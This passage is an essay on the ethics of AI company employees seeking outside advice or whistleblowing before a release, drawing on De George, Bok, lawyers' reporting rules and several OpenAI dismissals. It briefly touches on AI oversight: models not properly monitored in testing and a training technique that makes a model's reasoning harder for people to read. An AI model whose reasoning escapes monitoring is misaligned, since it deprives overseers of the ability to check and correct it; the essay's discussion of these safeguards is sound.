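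Executives do usually have more information, but they may not give a problem enough weight. In October 2026, 20 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI that two of its employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach. Constantin (2026) summarises their letter in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. The employees reportedly said that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing, and executives answered that only quick testing would keep the releases on schedule. If that is accurate, the executives knew about the problem and put the schedule first. But one warning that came true can't show how often executives misjudge such problems, because warnings that come to nothing rarely reach Congress.

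Correcting a decision through the chain of command takes time. If the evaluator's manager, the head of safety and the board each took three days to answer in turn, she would get the last answer on the ninth day, two days after the release. She also identifies herself to the company when she reports a concern, perhaps before she has had any advice on protecting herself.

The case for secrecy is strong for information that could do harm in the wrong hands, such as a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or a method of getting weapons instructions from the model. It is much weaker for the length of a test, and it doesn't apply to a general question that contains no company information.

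### De George's conditions

The philosopher Richard De George gave the best-known version of the argument in the early 1980s. One of his examples was the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire when another car hit it from behind. He argued that Ford's engineers had a duty to tell their superiors about the danger but were not morally obliged to go public.

He set out five conditions. The first three together make it permissible to go public, and all five make it a duty.

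| De George's condition | The evaluator's position |
|---|---|
| The product will do serious and considerable harm to the public | Unclear: she puts the chance of a missed serious problem at 10 percent |
| The employee has told her immediate superior | Not yet |
| She has exhausted the internal procedures, up to the board if possible | Not yet |
| She has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer | She may be able to show that the test was short, but not that this matters |
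| She has good reason to think that going public will bring about the change, and that success is worth the risk to her | Unclear |

On this view, she is not yet permitted to go public and has no duty to. But De George requires convincing evidence only for a duty to go public, not for permission. An employee who had tried every internal route could therefore publicly accuse the company without such evidence, which seems too permissive when 20 colleagues might each make the same mistake. I think anyone who publicly accuses a company should have evidence that would persuade an impartial observer, whether or not she has a duty to speak.

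In another respect, the conditions are too strict. An employee can seldom exhaust every procedure in the week before a launch, and the company controls how long each one takes. The philosopher Michael Davis also objected in 1996 that whistleblowers usually speak too late to prevent the harm, so a theory built on preventing it fits few real cases. He based the duty on complicity instead. On his account, an employee should speak if her own work would otherwise contribute to serious wrongdoing. That could apply to the evaluator if the company relied on her signature to show that it had tested the final version properly. But Davis also required her belief in the wrongdoing to be justified and true, so she would still need to find out whether three days was enough.

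### Bok's three elements

Sissela Bok, a philosopher known for her work on lying and secrecy, described whistleblowing in 1980 as a combination of dissent, breach of loyalty and accusation. A whistleblower publicly disagrees with those in authority. She speaks out against her own organization, although she neither runs it nor has the job of policing it. She holds particular people responsible for a present or imminent danger.

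Bok argues that each element brings its own obligations. Someone who dissents has to get the facts right and be sure that they matter to the public. Because the dissenter also breaches loyalty, she should treat going public as a last resort. She owes fairness to the people she accuses, which includes examining her own motives and, if she can, making the accusation under her own name.

Bok accepted that people could skip internal routes if the routes didn't fit the problem, if there was no time, or if the institution was so corrupt or coercive that it would silence them. An AI company employee with concerns a few days before a launch could easily qualify on grounds of time. But the lack of time doesn't make her concern more likely to be correct, and it gives her less opportunity to check whether she should go outside the company.

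### Lawyers who must report up

The American Bar Association's model rule 1.13 covers the chain of command for lawyers who represent an organisation. Their client is the organisation, not its chief executive. If a lawyer knows that someone there is breaking the law, or a legal duty to the organisation, in a way that is likely to injure it substantially, the lawyer must normally take the matter to a higher authority, and to the board if necessary. If the board won't deal with a clear breach of the law, the lawyer may reveal confidential information, but only as far as necessary to prevent substantial injury to the organisation. California's version also requires lawyers to go to a higher authority, but does not let them take the matter outside the organisation on this ground.

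The SEC has a similar rule for lawyers who practise before it. They must report evidence of a material violation to the company's chief legal officer, or to that officer and the chief executive. If they get no appropriate response, they go to the board or one of its committees. A lawyer who reasonably believes that telling the executives would be futile may go straight to the board's audit committee.

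An AI company could adopt that exception for futility, so that an evaluator who believed the executives themselves had shortened the test could go directly to the board's safety committee. A duty to report would also help her, because she could cite it. Executives expect a lawyer to report up because the profession's rules require it, but an evaluator with no such duty appears to be choosing to go over her manager's head.

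The rest of the rule suits AI less well. It protects the organisation rather than the public from injury, and it covers breaches of legal duties but not dangers that are still legal. It is useful here mainly because lawyers who must report up may also consult an outside lawyer about their own duties, and may reveal client secrets to do so. The profession evidently sees no conflict between a strict chain of command and confidential outside advice.

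### Whether people go inside first

In the SEC's 2021 figures, about three-quarters of award recipients who were current or former employees had first tried to resolve the matter internally. That share includes those who had told nobody but understood that a supervisor or compliance officer already knew. The SEC can raise an award for someone who used the company's own reporting system. If someone goes to the SEC within 120 days of reporting internally, the SEC treats their information as if it had arrived on the date of the internal report.

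The best recent dataset gives a much lower figure. Beri and Baker drew their 30 cases from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower support group. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. Exactly half of the whistleblowers made their first report inside the organisation. By their last report, at least 25 of the 30 had gone outside.

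Even in a random sample of 30, a result of one half would be consistent with a true share of about 31 to 69 percent. Selecting famous cases is a bigger problem, because it leaves out employees whose concerns the company quietly fixed. Suppose 90 of 100 employees raise a concern internally first and ten go straight to outsiders. If the company satisfies or discourages 80 of the 90, only the other ten also go outside. A list of public whistleblowers would then contain 20 people, half of whom had raised the concern internally first, although the true share was 90 percent.

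A British study by Wim Vandekerckhove and Arron Phillips avoids some of this bias because it used 868 cases from a whistleblowing advice line, many of which never became public. People generally raised a concern two or even three times internally before going outside, if they went outside at all. With each attempt, they tended to look for a more independent recipient. Beri and Baker found the same movement outwards in the famous cases they studied.

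Most employees therefore probably raise concerns internally first without being told to. But these studies count reports, so they would miss anyone who asked an expert a question and then dropped the matter. Nobody has shown whether outside advice makes people more or less likely to use their company's own channels. Labenz's friends sent him to OpenAI's board, but that is a single case. Tom, who used the answers he got to argue for a change inside his company, is a fictional example from AIWI.

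### Does asking for advice break the chain?

A chain of command determines who hears a concern and who decides what to do about it. An employee who asks an outside adviser a general question has not reported a concern or given the adviser any power over the release. Her managers lose nothing if the answer reassures her, and if it worries her, she can still go to them first, with a clearer account of the problem.

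Bok's elements support the same conclusion. By asking the rewritten question, about which later changes make older test results unreliable, the evaluator neither dissents publicly nor accuses anyone. Some managers would still call this disloyal, but it is much like reading a textbook on the subject.

Asking an independent expert a general question can even help an employee follow De George's conditions. The expert is close to the impartial observer he had in mind, so the employee can find out what evidence would persuade such a person before she accuses anyone. She can't learn from a general question whether her own evidence is good enough. Her lawyer would have to show it to an expert.

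Employers can reasonably object that they can't see what the employee asked. A manager who learns that a tester has been messaging an outside researcher doesn't know whether the tester asked about test lengths in general or described the unreleased model. If the company trusted every employee to keep questions general, some would reveal too much by mistake, and a few would do it on purpose. When an employee goes outside first, the manager may also hear the concern only after an outsider has shaped it.

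### Three tests

Three tests can help to separate a harmless question from a breach of trust:

- **Information:** did anything leave that the company had a right to keep secret?
- **Job:** did the employee's work include talking to this person about this subject?
- **Aim:** was she trying to learn something, or to put pressure on the company?

The information test is the easiest to apply in advance, because she can reread her question before she sends it. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI relied on a similar test when he criticised the Right to Warn letter in 2024. In remarks that Zvi reproduced, he wrote that AI staff had always been free to voice fears of catastrophe in public, with their leaders' support, as long as they didn't disclose confidential information. Zvi doubted that this was the only limit on what staff could say.

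The job test can justify sharing confidential material, as when a company asks an employee to brief an outside evaluator. But getting advice for herself is rarely part of an employee's job. She doesn't need her manager's permission to see a doctor about stress at work, so asking an outsider a question that contains no secrets shouldn't be held against her because it falls outside her job.

Other people can't easily check someone's aim. A campaigner can phrase a demand as a question, and someone who wants to learn may start pressing once she gets a worrying answer. The evaluator can test whether she is looking for advice by asking herself if she would accept a well-argued reply that three days was enough.

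### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* identified the second researcher as Pavel Izmailov, who worked on AI reasoning.

Aschenbrenner gave his account on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that June. According to Zvi's summary, he had written a memo warning that OpenAI was failing to protect its models and methods from spies, especially Chinese ones. After a major security incident, he shared the memo with the board, and HR gave him an official warning for it. He says that when OpenAI later fired him, he was told the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again.

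The official reason was mainly the document he had shared six months earlier. It set out ideas about future safety, and he had sent it to three external researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). He says he had removed the confidential parts. Asked what was still confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people) by 2027 or 2028. He replied that his team's public mission already implied those dates. OpenAI also accused him of not being forthcoming about who had received the document, and objected to his discussing policy with a think tank and a friend. He says several dozen former colleagues confirmed that such conversations were normal.

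OpenAI's public account is much shorter. Spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois told the New York Times in July 2024 that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that those concerns had not led to his departure. She disputed his description of OpenAI's security and said the company had dealt with the incident and told the board about it before he joined.

Aschenbrenner and OpenAI disagree about whether he lost his job because of the memo, and outsiders can't settle it without the documents and a record of the meeting. He turned down shares worth nearly a million dollars rather than sign OpenAI's exit papers, which suggests he wanted to be free to speak, but he could be sincere and still be wrong about why he lost his job.

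The document was close to a third opinion, since he shared it with outside experts for comment. He applied the information test himself and thought he had passed, but his employer disagreed about one line. An insider who wants to be safe should therefore leave out anything the company might call confidential, even if she believes it is already public.

The memo never left the organisation, and the board is at the top of the chain of command. If his account is right, OpenAI punished him for skipping the levels below the board. Employees told to "go inside first" may reasonably assume that they can go straight to the board, so a company that wants them to raise concerns one level at a time should put that rule and its exceptions in writing.

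### Three dismissals in October 2026

OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026 also concerns contact with outsiders, but the facts are less clear. On 1 September, The Information published an article about a technique behind Astra, OpenAI's new model. The technique reportedly improved the model's performance but made its reasoning harder for people to read. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and looked for the source.

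According to the Free Press Journal, which relied on the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's security team called the three into meetings that month. It asked them to unlock their personal phones and then show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI reportedly suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research. Constantin reports that OpenAI found that disappearing messages were turned on in their chats with Greenblatt.

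OpenAI first said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. It later alleged a pattern of misconduct with several violations, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). The company denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. The three responded with their letter of 8 October and separate social media posts.

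| | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their account | Authority they claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | He talked to METR about the Hugging Face breach and followed the policies of the time | He was the technical contact for METR's investigation |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He worked on an agreement between companies to keep AI reasoning readable, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything | Board members and executives knew of the work, and he checked with his managers |
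| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked |

Korbak and colleagues deny leaking to The Information and say they don't know who did. They say the article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning nobody can monitor. They had also heard a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

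It is unclear how much the dismissals had to do with outside evaluators. OpenAI did not link them to METR when it spoke to Fortune. But NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the mishandling went beyond the three employees' work with an outside evaluation group. "Beyond" suggests that this work was at least part of the complaint. METR declined to comment.

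OpenAI had allowed both METR and Greenblatt's organization, Redwood Research, to examine its internal records on the breach, so a conversation with Greenblatt could have been part of the job or a private one about something else. The public doesn't know what the messages contained.

OpenAI had not publicly identified the information or the policies at issue. It did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies the three had broken, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). Employers often say little about dismissals because they expect a lawsuit or want to protect other staff, so OpenAI's silence doesn't show that the charges are false. But its staff can't learn from an unexplained dismissal what they are allowed to do.

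The House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions on 29 October and wanted answers by 13 November. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for talking to safety groups. Without those answers, or an independent review, outsiders can't say which side is right.

Both sides could be partly right. A company can ask an employee to talk to an evaluator and still have good reason to object to something he said. Korbak and colleagues say OpenAI was writing its policies during the investigation, so the employee could also have broken a rule that nobody had explained to him.

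### Comparing the disputes

The tests give different answers in these cases, partly because the facts are in dispute.

| Contact | Did secrets leave? | Part of the job? | To learn or to press? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator's general question | No | No | To learn |
| Labenz's talks with friends in 2022 | Yes, about an unreleased model | No | Mainly to learn |
| Aschenbrenner's document | Disputed | He says it was normal practice | To learn |
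| Aschenbrenner's memo to the board | No | Disputed | To press |
| Korbak's contact with METR | Disputed | Yes, though its limits are unclear | To inform an investigation |
| Balesni's work between companies | Disputed | He says yes | To press for an agreement |

Wang's case doesn't fit, because the reason she says OpenAI gave her involves no outside contact.

I would first ask whether any confidential information leaves the company. If none does, the employee has done the company little wrong, whatever her job or her reason for seeking advice. If she has to share some, she needs either the company's permission, preferably in writing, or a legal right to share it, such as the right to tell her own lawyer. Her reason matters less, but it affects how the contact will look if the company finds out.

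Even if she passes the information test, her employer may suspect her, especially after someone else leaks. Suppose 200 employees know about a secret design and ten of them often talk to outside researchers. One of the 200 leaks it, and each of the ten is five times as likely to be the source as each of the others. Any particular one of the ten has only about a 2 percent chance of being the leaker, and there is a 79 percent chance that the leaker is not among the ten. But investigators can easily identify the ten, so they will probably start with them.

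The phone checks also weaken some common privacy advice. A private phone keeps a conversation off the company's systems, but the company can ask to see the phone, and an employee who refuses may lose her job. Disappearing messages hide the conversation from such a search, but they can look like an attempt to hide something and leave an innocent person unable to show what she wrote. AIWI's service has a similar drawback because it deletes conversations. The evaluator could give her lawyer a copy of her general question so that she can later prove it contained no secrets, without keeping the text on her phone.

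### What advisers should do

An adviser who acts on an evaluator's harmless question can turn it into something her employer could fairly object to. If the adviser phones the launch manager or a journalist about her concern, the evaluator has in effect reported it, even though she only asked a question. Advisers should therefore not act for the evaluator, unless they are lawyers she has hired, who act on her instructions and owe her a professional duty. Advisers should also not recruit her for a campaign while she is still deciding what she thinks.

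Advisers also should not tell an employee to break her contract, and AIWI already instructs its experts not to. She would bear most of the consequences, and the company might sue the adviser for encouraging the breach. If she starts to describe the unreleased model, the adviser should stop her and ask for a more general version. But advisers shouldn't assume that every confidentiality clause is valid, because the law overrides some of them. If an adviser suspects that a clause can't stop the employee from going to a regulator, the adviser can suggest that she ask a lawyer about it without advising her to break her contract.

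A good adviser would also ask early on who she has already spoken to and who inside the company would know the missing fact. The adviser can then help her word a neutral question for that person. For example, she could ask what has changed since the last full round of tests, rather than why the company cut the final round short.

It would be irresponsible, however, for an adviser to send everyone back to internal channels without mentioning the risks. In Beri and Baker's sample, between 20 and 30 percent of the whistleblowers unjustly lost their jobs. Reporting damaged the careers of 43 to 57 percent and helped those of 17 to 30 percent. Famous cases like these are probably worse than average, so the figures don't measure the evaluator's own risk, but they are high enough to justify a warning.

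An adviser should warn against an internal route, or at least against using it before seeing a lawyer, if:

- the person who would receive the report made the decision in question
- the company has recently punished someone for a similar report
- so few people know the facts that an anonymous report would identify her
- someone might alter or delete the evidence once they heard of the concern
- the company is unlikely to answer before the harm occurs.

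AIWI's experts don't know where the insider works, so they can't say whether her company's channels are safe, but they can give her this list to check herself. They should also explain which sign worries them, because a campaigner may be too quick to call an internal channel unsafe and a former executive may be too slow.

An unsafe reporting route doesn't automatically justify going public, since the evaluator might be able to go to a different executive, the board or a regulator. If her manager had shortened the test and a colleague told her that the model had changed a lot, she could see a lawyer that day and then take the concern to whoever approves the release.
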